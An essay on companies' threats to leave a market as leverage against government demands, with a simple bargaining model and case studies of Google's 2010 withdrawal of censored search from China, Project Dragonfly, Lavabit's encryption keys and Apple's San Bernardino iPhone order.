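# Threats to leave a market as a check on government demands of AI developers

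## How a threat to leave works, and when it should succeed

An exit threat is a company's statement that it will withdraw a product from a market or a customer rather than meet a government's demand. Technology companies have made such threats over censorship, access to encrypted messages and laws that make them pay for news. AI developers face the same choice when a government asks them to help with surveillance, allow unrestricted military use of a model, or change the model itself. According to Geist (2026), in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 282*, the encrypted messaging service Signal was one of a growing number of companies that said in autumn 2026 that they would leave Canada or withdraw services over Bill C-22, which would make them retain data about users' communications and install surveillance capabilities.

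A Canadian minister who hears Signal's threat has to judge whether the company would really leave and whether its departure would matter enough to change the bill. An exit threat is credible when the government has reason to believe it, because leaving would harm the company less than complying. It has leverage when it changes what the government does. Credibility isn't enough for that, since a minister can be sure a company will leave and still think the law is worth losing it.

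### What a company can withdraw

A company that leaves a foreign market gives up everything it earns there, and everyone in the country who used the product loses it. Few companies need to go that far. They can instead make a partial exit, withdrawing one feature, one model or one line of business while staying in the country. Both kinds of threat can appear in a single dispute. Providers of virtual private networks, which hide a user's internet traffic from the network operator, threatened either to leave Canada or to curtail their services there, according to Global News' *Signal, DuckDuckGo among firms weighing Canada exit over lawful access bill*.

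A threat of partial exit is easier to believe because the company would lose less by carrying it out. But the country would lose less too, so officials can more easily ignore the threat. Withdrawing a feature can also give the government what it wants, if that feature was the obstacle. If officials want to read stored files and the company responds by withdrawing the encryption that protected them, the company has avoided building a back door, but the officials can now get at the files.

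A company can also refuse to sell to a government while still selling to everyone else in the country. The public then loses nothing directly. The ministry or agency that wanted the product bears the loss, and how much it loses depends mostly on whether another supplier can provide the service and will accept the demand. Because the government also makes the laws, it may be able to hurt the company in ways an ordinary customer cannot.

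All of this depends on whether the government is the company's host or home government. A host government governs a foreign country where the company sells, while the home government governs the country where the company has its headquarters, staff and main assets. Canada is a host for Signal, an American company, which would lose its Canadian users by leaving. Canada is home for Psiphon, a Toronto company whose software helps people evade censorship, so leaving would mean moving the company itself. Mackay (2026), in *Toronto-Based VPN Provider Plans to Quit Canada Over Lawful-Access Bill*, reports that Psiphon also plans to leave if the bill passes.

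Raymond Vernon, whose books founded the study of relations between multinational companies and states, anticipated this second sort of conflict. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden 2000) traces the idea through his work: a multinational operates globally and a state only within its borders, but the state gives the company its legal standing there. This applies to home governments as much as to hosts. By 1998 Vernon thought that European and Japanese companies were becoming less tied to their home countries and were threatening to leave unless their governments gave them more privileges. In the United States, the ties run in both directions. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) describes the relationship between the largest technology companies and the federal government as both close and marked by conflict, and treats this as a structural feature of how the country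 develops and finances technology. A company that fell out with the federal government would be in conflict with a sponsor that also uses it as an instrument of power.

### Making the threat believable

The usual terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are dissatisfied with a firm, an organisation or a state can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). A threat to leave is a form of voice that relies on the possibility of exit. A legislative committee listens more closely to a company that might leave, particularly an important one. But once the company has left, it can no longer make the threat, and it has much less standing to argue about the country's laws. When leaving would hurt both sides, they share an interest in avoiding it and so have something to bargain over.

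Thomas Schelling, another economist, studied that bargaining in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He considered situations in which more for one party means less for the other, but both would rather settle than break off. Each party could concede a little more if it had to, and the other knows it. Schelling argued that a party can gain by giving up its own ability to concede. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. Simply refusing to go higher gives the seller little reason to believe him. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total. That is more than the house is worth to him, so he has good reason to refuse. Once the seller has seen the bet, he can either take $16,000 or lose the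 sale.

Some companies don't need such devices. If complying would ruin its product, a company that threatens to leave is only saying what it would do anyway, and it just has to provide the evidence. A company that would ultimately rather comply than leave is in a harder position, because it wants the government to expect a departure that would hurt them both. Schelling noted that a party in this position has every reason to commit itself in advance, since the threat is meant to influence the other side and never has to be carried out if it succeeds.

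Companies most often commit themselves to a threat by staking their reputation on it. A company that publicly declares it will never comply damages its reputation if it later does, and the damage is greater if it has many similar negotiations ahead. Schelling argued that a party has an advantage if it can show that conceding would weaken its position in other negotiations. A company selling in fifty countries can say that the other forty-nine will ask for whatever it gives one government. He also thought that a commitment holds better when it rests on a principle than on a quantity. "We do not build back doors" is easier to defend than a promise to hand over no more than 200 accounts a year, because nobody can explain why 201 would be intolerable.

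These methods work only if others can see both the pledge and the final outcome, because otherwise the company doesn't risk its reputation by breaking the pledge. Vague wording also weakens this sort of commitment. If a company could concede and still claim to have kept its promise, officials who notice the loophole will expect the company to use it.

In *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, Slantchev (2014) disproves the common argument that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than the party making it. Schelling's example was the driver of a new car who threatens to smash into an old one. Similarly, a company that would lose more from leaving than the country would may still be believed, provided it would lose even more by complying. Slantchev groups the ways of gaining credibility into reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs,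 and manipulating risk.

Governments can use the same tactics. In Schelling's account, the best defence against a threat is to act before anyone makes it, and the next best is to be visibly committed to acting. A minister whose bill is still in committee can amend it with little political damage. Once Parliament has passed the law and the minister has defended it on television, retreat is a public defeat. So threats to leave should work better against proposals than against orders already in force. If the company and the government both commit before either knows what the other has done, the company leaves even though neither wanted that.

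### What the government stands to lose

Governments often give way to business without being threatened. The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained why in "The Market as Prison" (1982, reprinted in Ferguson and Rogers, *The Political Economy*). In a market society, business people organise work and investment, and a government can't order them to invest as it orders its officials, so it has to induce them. If a reform lowers expected profits, businesses invest and hire less, and voters then remove the politicians, even though businesses made those decisions. Lindblom called this an "automatic punishing recoil" because it happens without a conspiracy or even a wish to punish. In his own town, a chemical plant gave off fumes that irritated people's eyes, and town and state officials hesitated to stop it because they feared the plant would move to another state.

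He added that business people often exaggerate, predicting dire results from rules they know they can live with. He thought Chrysler had almost certainly done this when it blamed environmental regulation for most of its financial trouble. A minister who has heard many such predictions has reason to discount the next one, even if it is true.

Lindblom's mechanism only partly fits technology companies. A chemical plant employs people in the town, but a foreign company that sells a messaging service or an AI model over the internet may employ almost nobody in the country. Its departure would cause inconvenience, lost productivity or weaker security long before it raised unemployment. Lindblom's argument also concerns business in general, while an exit threat usually comes from one firm, whose competitors may be glad to take its customers. EUI's more recent *Between retreat and return* argues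 that states now rely on large technology companies for digital infrastructure and sometimes for running public services, and that this gives the companies an unprecedented capacity to influence government decisions. On that view, an AI developer has much more leverage over a government if tax office or hospital systems run on its model than if it offers a popular chatbot with three close rivals.

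A company's bargaining position can also weaken over time. Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) introduced this idea as the obsolescing bargain, and *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out its steps. Before a multinational invests, it can choose among several countries, so the host government has to court it. Once it has put money into a mine or a refinery, it cannot move those assets, which gives the government leverage over it. Meanwhile, local firms learn the business and could replace it. The government comes to feel that it is getting too little and asks for more, from higher taxes to ownership of the whole enterprise.

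Vernon had in mind the oil and mining companies of the 1970s, when governments in developing countries seized their subsidiaries. Even in those cases, the outcome varied. When Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, obtained nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got nothing. Eden and colleagues also cite research on Canada's National Energy Program, which the multinational oil companies defeated by enlisting their home government, the US, and partially leaving Canada, moving their rigs out and cancelling new investment.

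Outside natural resources, the evidence for the obsolescing bargain is weak. Manufacturers, especially in high technology, mostly kept their bargaining power after they had invested, because their plants were smaller and easier to move, their knowledge was hard to copy, and the host country wanted their next product as well as the current one. In Mexico's car industry, the government's position was strongest when foreign companies entered, and the companies gained power as they became more integrated into the local economy. Either pattern could apply to AI developers. A developer that serves a country from computers abroad and releases a better model every few months has few assets there to seize and keeps offering products the country will want. If it has built data centres in the country, the government can threaten to seize them. Any developer also has less bargaining power if a rival's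 model is nearly as good.

### A simple model

A small model makes these arguments easier to compare. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented.

Let compliance cost the company C. Leaving costs it L in lost business, and the state can add a punishment P, for example by cancelling other contracts. The threat is credible if

C > L + P.

Suppose complying costs the company C = 5 and leaving costs it L = 3. With no punishment, the company leaves. A punishment of P = 4 raises the cost of leaving to 7, so the company complies, though its opinion of the demand hasn't changed. Sunk assets of the kind Vernon described raise L, because a company that abandons a data centre loses the use of it.

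For the government, let compliance be worth V. If the company departs, the country suffers a loss D, which is whatever users and public bodies still lack after they have switched to the alternatives. Substitutes, however, will supply a share s of what the government wanted, so a departure leaves it with sV − D. Officials cannot see C and L exactly. Let q be the chance, as they judge it, that the company is bluffing and will comply if they insist. Dropping the demand leaves things as they were, which counts as zero. The government therefore gives way if

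qV + (1 − q)(sV − D) < 0.

If V = 10, D = 8 and s = 0.2, the government gets 2 from the substitutes and loses 8 when the company leaves, a net −6. Insisting is then worth 10q − 6(1 − q), or 16q − 6, where q is the government's estimate of the chance that the company is bluffing. This is negative when q is below 0.375, so the government gives way.

Now let D = 1 and s = 0.9. If the company leaves, the government gains 9 from the substitutes and loses 1, so it comes out 8 ahead. It therefore insists whatever q is, and even a fully credible threat gives the company no leverage. The company can have leverage only if D is greater than sV.

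Holding V at 10 and D at 8 shows how quickly substitutes use up a company's influence.

| Share of V that substitutes supply (s) | Government's result if the company leaves (sV − D) | Government gives way if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | −6 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | −3 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | −1 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 or more | 0 or more | never |

Punishment affects the government's decision as well as the company's, because it changes q. Suppose officials know that L is 3 but know only that C lies between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. Without punishment, the company is bluffing if C is below 3, so q is 0.3, and the government gives way when V = 10, D = 8 and s = 0.2. With a punishment of 4, the company complies unless C exceeds 7, so q rises to 0.7 and the government insists. Any punishment above 0.75 would make the government insist, because q would then exceed 0.375. A fairly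 mild sanction can therefore defeat a threat that would otherwise have worked, and the state never has to impose it if the company complies.

In the model, a threat to leave needs a small L to be credible and a large D to give the company leverage, and the two seldom occur together. A company that does little business in a country loses little by leaving, but usually few people there would miss it, while one that the whole country depends on is probably earning too much to go. The exceptions are products that bring in little money locally but matter a great deal to their users, such as a free service with no close equivalent. Against a home government, D may be very large, but so are L and P, which puts the difficulty mainly on the company's side.

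### What the model leaves out

The model treats each dispute in isolation, but companies deal with many governments, and governments with many companies. Suppose a company would lose 2 by complying in one country and 3 by leaving. It should comply. But if complying would prompt other governments to make the same demand, and the company would lose a further 2 as a result, its total loss from complying would be 4, so it should leave. An outsider who looked only at that one market would think the company had acted irrationally, or that it had been bluffing and the government had called its bluff. The government also has a reputation to protect, because a regulator that gives way to one company can expect others to seek concessions too.

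Domestic politics also affects the decision, because V and D stand for the interests of a whole country but a minister decides. Losing a service that millions of voters use every day is worse for a minister than an equal loss spread thinly across the economy. Being seen to surrender to a foreign company also damages the government's standing, while the model sets the loss from giving way at zero. If the government loses 3 in standing by giving way, then with V = 10, D = 8 and s = 0.2 it does so only when q is below 0.19, half the earlier figure. A loud public threat may therefore persuade officials that the company is serious but also make it harder for them to back down.

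The choice between full compliance and departure is a simplification, because the government could also narrow its demand. Suppose a narrower demand would cost the company 2 and be worth 4 to the government. A company with L = 3 would accept it, and the government would do better than if it dropped the demand or drove the company out. Schelling thought a party ready to concede needs an excuse, preferably a new reading of its old commitment that the other side can accept. The two sides often word such settlements so that each can say it held firm, which makes it hard to tell afterwards who gave way.

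Many threats to leave a market never become public. An official who drops a clause after a phone call leaves little trace, and so does a company that quietly does what it was asked. The available evidence comes from public cases, which leave out unknown numbers of demands that officials withdrew or companies met in private.

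## Google's withdrawal from Chinese search in 2010

Google began offering search in Chinese in 2000, from computers outside China and without removing anything from its results. In the autumn of 2002, users in China suddenly couldn't reach it. Google chose not to set up in the country and accept its rules, and most access returned within about two weeks. Schrage (2006), then the company's vice president for public affairs, gave this account to a US House committee in *Testimony of Google Inc*. Chinese network operators still filtered traffic at the border, so Google.com was unreachable about a tenth of the time, and its pages took more than seven times as long to load as those of Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. By the estimates Schrage cited, Baidu's market share rose from 2.5% in 2003 to 46% in 2005, while Google's fell below 30%.

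Only servers inside China would fix the delays. To run them, Google needed a licence as an internet content provider, which would require it to remove links to material illegal in China. It launched Google.cn on those terms in January 2006. It told users when it had removed results, kept Gmail and its blogging service out of the country so that it would hold no private messages there, and left the unfiltered Google.com running. Schrage estimated that filtering would affect fewer than 2% of searches. He said Google would "not hesitate to reconsider" if it couldn't achieve its goals.

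A day earlier, the Committee to Protect Journalists had argued in *CPJ urges Internet companies to put principles before profits in China* (2006) that Western internet companies should use their superior technology and market dominance as leverage to resist censorship. Google was not dominant in China. It was losing users to a local rival when it entered and was still a distant second four years later.

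### From the announcement to the licence renewal

In mid-December 2009 Google detected an attack from China on its network. The intruders stole intellectual property from Google and also attacked at least twenty other large companies. Google concluded that one of their main aims was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, though they reached only two accounts and didn't see the text of any message. Its investigators also found that, separately from this attack, outsiders had been routinely entering the accounts of dozens of people in the United States, China and Europe who campaigned for human rights in China, probably after stealing their passwords or infecting their computers.

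Google made all this public on 12 January 2010, in a statement that the Economic Observer reprinted in *Google to Stop Censoring Search Results in China*. The company said it was no longer willing to filter Google.cn, citing the attacks and a year of tightening censorship. It would spend the next few weeks discussing with the government whether it could legally run an unfiltered search engine, and it acknowledged that it might have to close the site and perhaps its Chinese offices. Google had accepted the filtering rule in 2006, so it was asking the government to waive an established law for one foreign company.

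The talks lasted ten weeks, and little about them became public. On 18 March, Powell (2010) wrote in *Who wins when Google leaves China?* that Chinese officials had only just admitted they were talking to Google. Google was still censoring its results then, so the government had lost nothing yet.

On 22 March Google stopped censoring search results on Google.cn and began sending the site's visitors to its Hong Kong site, which offered uncensored results in the simplified characters that mainland readers use. Hong Kong is part of China but had no internet censorship of its own. In *A new approach to China* (2010), Google said the arrangement was entirely legal and acknowledged that the government could block it at any time. The exit was partial, since Google would continue research in China and keep a sales force there. The way Google had organised its business probably made this easier. CircleID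 (2010) understood that a joint venture held the content licence, while research and advertising ran through different companies.

The State Council Information Office, which oversaw online content, accused Google of breaking a "written promise" to follow Chinese internet law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China, Internet Freedom, and U.S. Policy*. Officials left the Hong Kong site reachable but put pressure on Google through its licence, which was due to expire on 30 June. They told Google that the automatic redirect was unacceptable and that they wouldn't renew the licence while it continued. Google wrote that without a licence it would "effectively go dark in China", as quoted by Knowledge at Wharton. Google then gave up the redirect and applied again, according to Leung's *Google compromises to avoid total shut down in China* (2010). Google.cn became a landing page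 with a link to the Hong Kong site, alongside services such as music and translation that needed no filtering. Google announced on 9 July that the government had renewed the licence, according to Weintraub's *Google gets Chinese license* (2010).

Some analysts called this a compromise, and in a narrow sense it was, because the government had licensed a page that people used mainly to reach an uncensored search engine. But the government gave up very little, since it still filtered mainland users' connections to Hong Kong. More significantly, the government made the threat this time, and Google changed its site to satisfy it. Google had kept part of its business in China, and officials could still take that away.

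### What Google gave up

Google could easily afford to lose its Chinese revenue. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that Google was earning $300 million to $400 million a year in China at the time of the announcement, out of $22 billion worldwide. *Google profile in China shrinking* (McDonald, 2011) reports an estimate by the Beijing research firm Analysys that Google's Chinese revenue for 2010 was 2.6 billion yuan, about $409 million and less than 1.5% of the company's total. It also reports a spokeswoman's statement that revenue from China had grown over the year. Much of the growth Google hoped for was in selling advertisements to Chinese companies that wanted customers abroad. The government had reason to tolerate Google's sales offices, because local websites and advertisers benefited from them.

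Google's position in search got worse, but the size of the decline depends on the measure. The research firm iResearch, whose figures appear in Shanghai Daily's *Google loses market share to Baidu*, seems to have counted revenue. Analysys also published shares of search advertising revenue, which Netimperative reports, but McDonald describes Analysys's figures as shares of search traffic. *China's Information Control Practices and the Implications for the United States* (MacKinnon, 2010) puts Baidu's share at 58.4% at the end of 2009.

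| Measure | Period | Google | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search revenue (iResearch) | Q4 2009 to Q2 2010 | 32.8% to 27.3% | 64.8% to 70.8% |
| Search advertising revenue (Analysys) | Q4 2009 to Q4 2010 | 35.6% to 23.1% | 58.4% to 71.7% |
| Search traffic (Analysys) | Q1 to Q4 2010 | 30.9% to 19.6% | 64% to 75% |
| Search traffic (other researchers, cited by a Citigroup analyst) | Q4 2010 | 11% | 84% |

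The labels on the Analysys figures are not entirely reliable. McDonald calls 30.9% a share of traffic, but MacKinnon gives it as the next figure after 35.6%, which Netimperative describes as a share of revenue. In either Analysys series, Google lost more than a third of its share within a year. The decline continued, and by 2012 the Congressional Research Service put Google at 16% of the search market and Baidu at over 78%, without stating what it measured.

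Google lost some of its market share before it carried out its threat. Its share fell between the last quarter of 2009 and the first quarter of 2010, by 3.3 percentage points according to iResearch and 4.7 according to Analysys, although the redirect began only nine days before the quarter ended. Advertisers and users probably didn't want to depend on a service that might soon close. A company that threatens to leave can therefore lose customers while it is still negotiating.

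Powell reports that in the two months after the announcement, Baidu's share price rose by about 50% and Google's fell by 5%. Google's fall was larger than China's share of its sales, which would make sense if investors were also counting the growth Google might miss in China, though other news moves share prices too. China had about 105 million internet users when Schrage testified in 2006 and an estimated 500 million by 2012.

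Google's remaining business in China also ran into trouble. Sina, a large Chinese web portal, dropped Google's search service in 2011. The head of Analysys told McDonald that Chinese companies would "think twice" before any kind of relationship with Google. A government newspaper reported that three Google units were under investigation for possible tax offences, but Google denied breaking tax law. Google also complained that the authorities were obstructing Gmail while making it look like a technical fault, which the government denied. No evidence ties the tax inquiry to the search dispute, but a government can use such inquiries to put pressure on a company with offices in its country.

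### Why the threat won no concession

There was little reason to think Google was bluffing, since it had publicly committed itself on a point of principle and stood to lose less than 2% of its revenue. It also had interests outside China to protect. Google's director of US public policy testified in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Google and Internet Control in China* (2010) that more than 25 governments had blocked its services at some point by March 2010. MacKinnon, a researcher on Chinese censorship and a former CNN bureau chief in Beijing, told Knowledge at Wharton that censoring in China would have weakened Google's position with other governments, including that of the US.

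Some observers thought Google's stated principle was a cover for commercial failure. Fannin (2010), a business journalist who testified at the same US hearing as MacKinnon, wrote three days after the announcement that "It's easy to give up if you've already lost the battle." Baidu was ahead in Chinese-language search, had introduced mobile search and discussion boards sooner, and had built a network of advertising resellers in 200 cities. The head of Google China had resigned in September. Google had good reason to be disappointed, but this is weak evidence that it had lost, since by Fannin's own figures its share had doubled since mid-2006, from 15% to 31%, and Knowledge at Wharton describes the business as profitable. If Fannin was right, the threat to leave was even more credible, because Google no longer much wanted the business, but Google would not have had any more influence over the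 government.

The obstacle was Google's request to be exempt from self-censorship. In its March statement, the company reported that officials had been "crystal clear" throughout the talks that self-censorship was a "non-negotiable legal requirement". MacKinnon's testimony explains why an exemption would have caused the government problems. China blocks foreign websites at the border, but it makes companies censor sites inside the country by holding them liable for whatever appears on their services. A company that fails to satisfy officials can lose its licence. Every large Chinese internet company therefore employs a department to police its users. Some managers dislike this work, which an editor at Sina called a "real headache". Exempting Google would have given Baidu and Sina a strong case for the same treatment, because they would have been competing under a burden that a foreign rival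 did not share.

The government also had a substitute in Baidu, which censored its search results substantially more than Google.cn did, according to tests in 2006 and 2008. In November 2009, Baidu's chief executive was among twenty executives who received a government award for "self-discipline". Users who left Google for Baidu were therefore moving to a search engine that followed official wishes more closely. In the bargaining model, Baidu supplied everything the government wanted and possibly more, so Google could have had leverage only if its absence did a great deal of harm in other ways. Other companies were also ready to compete for Google's users. Tencent and Sohu were trying to hire its staff, and Microsoft's strategy chief told an official newspaper that his company was "here to stay".

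Publicity made a concession even harder. On 21 January, US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton raised concerns about China in a speech on internet freedom. Powell thought the Chinese government would never have negotiated over censorship, especially after the US government had taken up Google's cause. Any concession to Google would then also have looked like a concession to the United States.

The Chinese government had backed down from a demand on computer makers seven months before Google's announcement. In 2009 its information technology ministry ordered that every computer sold in China after 1 July carry a filtering program called Green Dam. Researchers found that it blocked political content, recorded what users did and left their machines open to attack. It also infringed an American company's intellectual property. Manufacturers, foreign governments, chambers of commerce and many Chinese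 internet users objected, and on 30 June the ministry postponed the requirement indefinitely. MacKinnon notes that local authorities soon required similar products that did not involve foreign companies or users.

The Green Dam case differed from Google's in several ways. The order was new and badly designed, and the whole computer industry opposed it, so the ministry couldn't turn to a more obliging supplier. It could also drop Green Dam and continue censoring by other means. The episode suggests that foreign companies could change Chinese policy when they acted together against a measure the government didn't really need.

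### What the loss did to Chinese users and firms

Most users noticed little change at first. A June 2010 survey by the research firm ChinaPolling found that Google's users were as satisfied as before, since they could still reach the Hong Kong site and Google.com. A few people in China expected harm. In March, the internet entrepreneur Tian Shuoning had argued that Google was the country's best tool for understanding the West, and that Baidu might need ten or twenty more years before Western users accepted it.

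Later research largely supports Tian on foreign knowledge. *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used the exit as a natural experiment on Chinese companies and found a large and lasting fall in the amount and quality of innovation among firms that relied on foreign knowledge. These firms cited fewer foreign patents, and the effect was stronger where they had fewer other sources of foreign information. *Information accessibility and export quality* (Li, Ding and Jia, 2024) found that the quality of Chinese exports also declined after the withdrawal.

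When Google left, Chinese investors lost a way to check what companies told them. In *Panda Games*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2018) measured the tone of mandatory announcements by listed Chinese companies, subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive ones and dividing by the length of the text. Announcements about foreign deals became more optimistic after the exit, but those about domestic deals didn't. This was probably because investors had used Google for foreign information and Baidu for local news, so managers could now exaggerate about foreign deals with less risk. When Wang, Yu and Zhang repeated the test with 200 randomly chosen exit dates, they didn't get the same result.

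These studies have trouble separating Google's decision from the government's. Wang and colleagues write that China banned all Google search sites on 30 March 2010 and that search has stayed blocked since. That can't be right, because a year later McDonald described the Hong Kong site as slow but reachable, and Google still had a substantial share of Chinese searches. Access did get worse in 2010, partly because Google had moved and partly because state filters slowed the connection. Firms that depended on foreign knowledge may also have suffered from other events of those years.

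Zheng and Wang avoid much of this difficulty by studying a different event, China's sudden and complete block of Google on 1 June 2014. Using US patents, they compared inventors in China with similar inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. After the block, the inventors in China drew on knowledge closer to what they already knew, and the economic value of their inventions fell. Most of the underlying documents were still online, but Zheng and Wang argue that access alone couldn't replace Google's help in finding and absorbing unfamiliar material.

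Google's absence did real harm, but the harm was spread across many laboratories and companies, and economists took years to measure it. Officials in 2010 couldn't have estimated it accurately, and no large group of voters or workers was going to confront them about it. In 2014 the government chose to block what remained of the service and has kept it blocked, which suggests that officials wouldn't have conceded even with better information.

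### Whether the exit succeeded in other ways

Google may not have expected to change Chinese law. Its January statement acknowledged that there might be no legal way to offer unfiltered search, and on that reading its aim was to stop taking part in censorship. It succeeded in that aim, because any filtering of its search results after March 2010 was done by the Chinese state. It is doubtful that users benefited, since the state's filters still blocked sensitive searches and those who gave up on the slower service mostly went to Baidu. Jeremy Goldkorn, who edited a website on Chinese media, told Knowledge at Wharton that the outcome was at best a "pyrrhic victory", with no real gain in freedom of expression.

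The benefit to Google's reputation in the United States is easier to see. In 2006 Tom Lantos, a congressman who had survived the Holocaust, compared American internet companies in China to Nazi collaborators. Two days after the redirect, members of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China praised Google's courage, and one member, Christopher Smith, said it had "fired a shot heard around the world". David Vise, who wrote a history of the company, thought this goodwill was very valuable because Google's main risk in America and Europe was that governments would treat it as a monopoly.

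Smith and his colleagues hoped that other companies would follow. At the same hearing, Go Daddy, the largest seller of internet domain names, announced that it would stop registering new .cn addresses because China had begun to demand photographs and signed forms from their owners. It would keep managing the addresses it had already sold. Smith called Go Daddy the first company to publicly follow Google's example. Microsoft instead tried to win Google's users.

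American policy changed slightly. Google asked Congress to make internet censorship part of trade negotiations, and it supported Smith's Global Online Freedom Act, which would have made companies report censorship demands to the State Department. Smith had first drafted the bill in 2006, and it had not become law by July 2012. Congress provided $50 million for internet freedom programmes over the three fiscal years to 2010, then $20 million in 2011 and $25 million in 2012. Annual funding rose, but the programme predated the dispute, and the increase can't be confidently credited to Google.

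### Project Dragonfly

In August 2018 the news site The Intercept revealed that Google had been building a censored search app for China, called Dragonfly, since the spring of 2017. Leaked documents showed the app would suppress results on subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. More than a thousand employees signed a protest letter. In October Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, defended the idea by saying the company could answer well over 99% of queries, which was close to the argument Schrage had made in 2006. Members of Congress from both parties also objected, and in July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

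Google had thus prepared to accept the condition it had rejected in 2010, although the Chinese government had offered it nothing in return. The market had grown much larger since then, which made staying out more expensive. Opposition to the reversal came mainly from Google's own staff and from American politicians, many of whom held the company to its earlier position. A public pledge can bind a company long after the dispute that produced it, even if later managers would rather abandon it.

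American AI developers have almost nothing in China to withdraw. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, and Anthropic also refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Chinese developers already supply the mainland market under rules that require them to control what their models produce.

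## Lavabit and Apple against their own government

Google could give up Chinese search because it was based elsewhere. When a company's own government makes the demand, the court that issues the order can reach the company's staff, bank accounts and owners. Lavabit, a small American provider of encrypted email, closed in August 2013 after a six-week fight over its encryption keys. Apple, which could hardly close or leave, fought a 2016 order to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead attacker's iPhone.

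### Lavabit's keys

Ladar Levison ran Lavabit by himself for about 400,000 users. Lavabit encrypted the stored email of paying subscribers so that, in theory, only they could read it. It also encrypted traffic between users and its servers. Anyone could lock data with a public key, but only a private key held by Lavabit could unlock it, an arrangement that the appeals judge Agee (2014), in *In Re: Under Seal*, compared to a padlock. Lavabit had five pairs of keys for all its customers, one for each email protocol it supported. Anyone with the private keys could read users' traffic in transit, including passwords, impersonate Lavabit's server, and sometimes decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

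Before it sought Lavabit's encryption keys, the government obtained an order on 28 June 2013 to collect metadata from one account for 60 days. This covered details such as who wrote to whom and when, but not the contents. Levison told FBI agents that day that he wouldn't comply. Two weeks later he offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it at the end of the 60 days, or daily for another $1,500. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and had no way to check what a hostile provider gave it. Levison then let the FBI install its own recording device, but without the keys the device couldn't pick out the target's data from the encrypted stream. By then the government also had a warrant for the keys.

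On 1 August a federal judge ordered Levison to hand over the keys by 5 p.m. the next day. He supplied an 11-page printout in 4-point type, most of it illegible. On 5 August the judge fined him $5,000 a day until the FBI had the keys in usable form. Levison surrendered them two days later and only then shut Lavabit down. The Next Web (2013) dates the shutdown announcement to 8 August.

Closing Lavabit therefore didn't defeat the demand for its keys, but it limited what the FBI could do with them, because the metadata order had about three weeks left and a closed service has no traffic to record. It also protected the other customers, whose future email would have been encrypted with keys the government now held. Levison believed that Lavabit could no longer present itself as secure once it had disclosed the keys, according to the ACLU of Virginia's *In Re: Grand Jury Proceedings*. The investigators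 lost more from his delaying tactics than from the closure, because they missed six weeks of data on their target before he complied.

Closing Lavabit earlier probably wouldn't have freed Levison from the court orders. They bound him personally as well as his company, and he would still have had the encryption keys after shutting down the servers. A court in a company's home country can take away the option of leaving, because closing the business doesn't end the owner's existing obligations to the court.

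A company can avoid this by closing before any order arrives. Silent Circle, another encrypted provider, shut its email service soon after Lavabit did. In a statement quoted in *Lavabit E-Mail Service Shut Down* (Schneier, 2013), it said it had received no government demand, "and this is why we are acting now". Schneier, a security expert, pointed out that Levison could close Lavabit because he didn't answer to public shareholders, and that the head of Facebook or Google would have been fired for trying the same thing.

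Levison appealed against the contempt ruling, and the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld it on 16 April 2014. He argued that the law on metadata collection didn't oblige him to give up keys, but he hadn't said so in the lower court. There he had offered one sentence, saying that handing over the keys would compromise all the secure communications on his network, which Judge Agee called a "vague statement of personal preference". Lavabit had also conceded that the government was entitled to the information. The contempt ruling rested on the warrant as well, but one valid ground was enough to uphold it, so the judges didn't consider Levison's constitutional objections. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* explains that the court left open whether the government can demand a provider's master keys.

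### The software the court wanted from Apple

On 2 December 2015, attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The next day the FBI seized an iPhone 5c used by one of them, Syed Rizwan Farook. The phone belonged to his employer, which agreed to the search, according to the ABA Journal's *Apple moves to vacate court order requiring it to develop software*. But Farook had set a passcode, and the phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

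Apple had no key to hand over. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Court-Ordered Access to Smart Phones* (2016), Apple and Google had encrypted phones by default since 2014 without keeping keys, so they couldn't easily unlock them even under a valid legal order. The government therefore asked for new software, and Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym granted the request on 16 February 2016 without first hearing from Apple.

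The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* required Apple to help the FBI guess the passcode by disabling the auto-erase function, letting the FBI submit passcodes electronically, and removing any delay between guesses beyond what the hardware caused. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, far too many to type by hand but manageable for a computer.

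The order suggested a software file that would run in the phone's temporary memory without changing its operating system or stored data. Apple would tie the file to the phone's unique identifier so that it ran only on that phone, and could keep the phone on its own premises while the FBI worked remotely. Apple could use another method if the government agreed. It had to tell the government what the work would cost, and had five business days to object that the burden was unreasonable.

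Apple also had to sign the file cryptographically so that the phone would accept it as genuine. Apple had given up the ability to decrypt its customers' phones, but it could still write software that those phones would accept. Lavabit had given up the ability to read its subscribers' stored email but kept the private keys to their traffic. Both companies had designed their products to make compliance impossible, and in both cases the government sought to use the one capability the company had kept.

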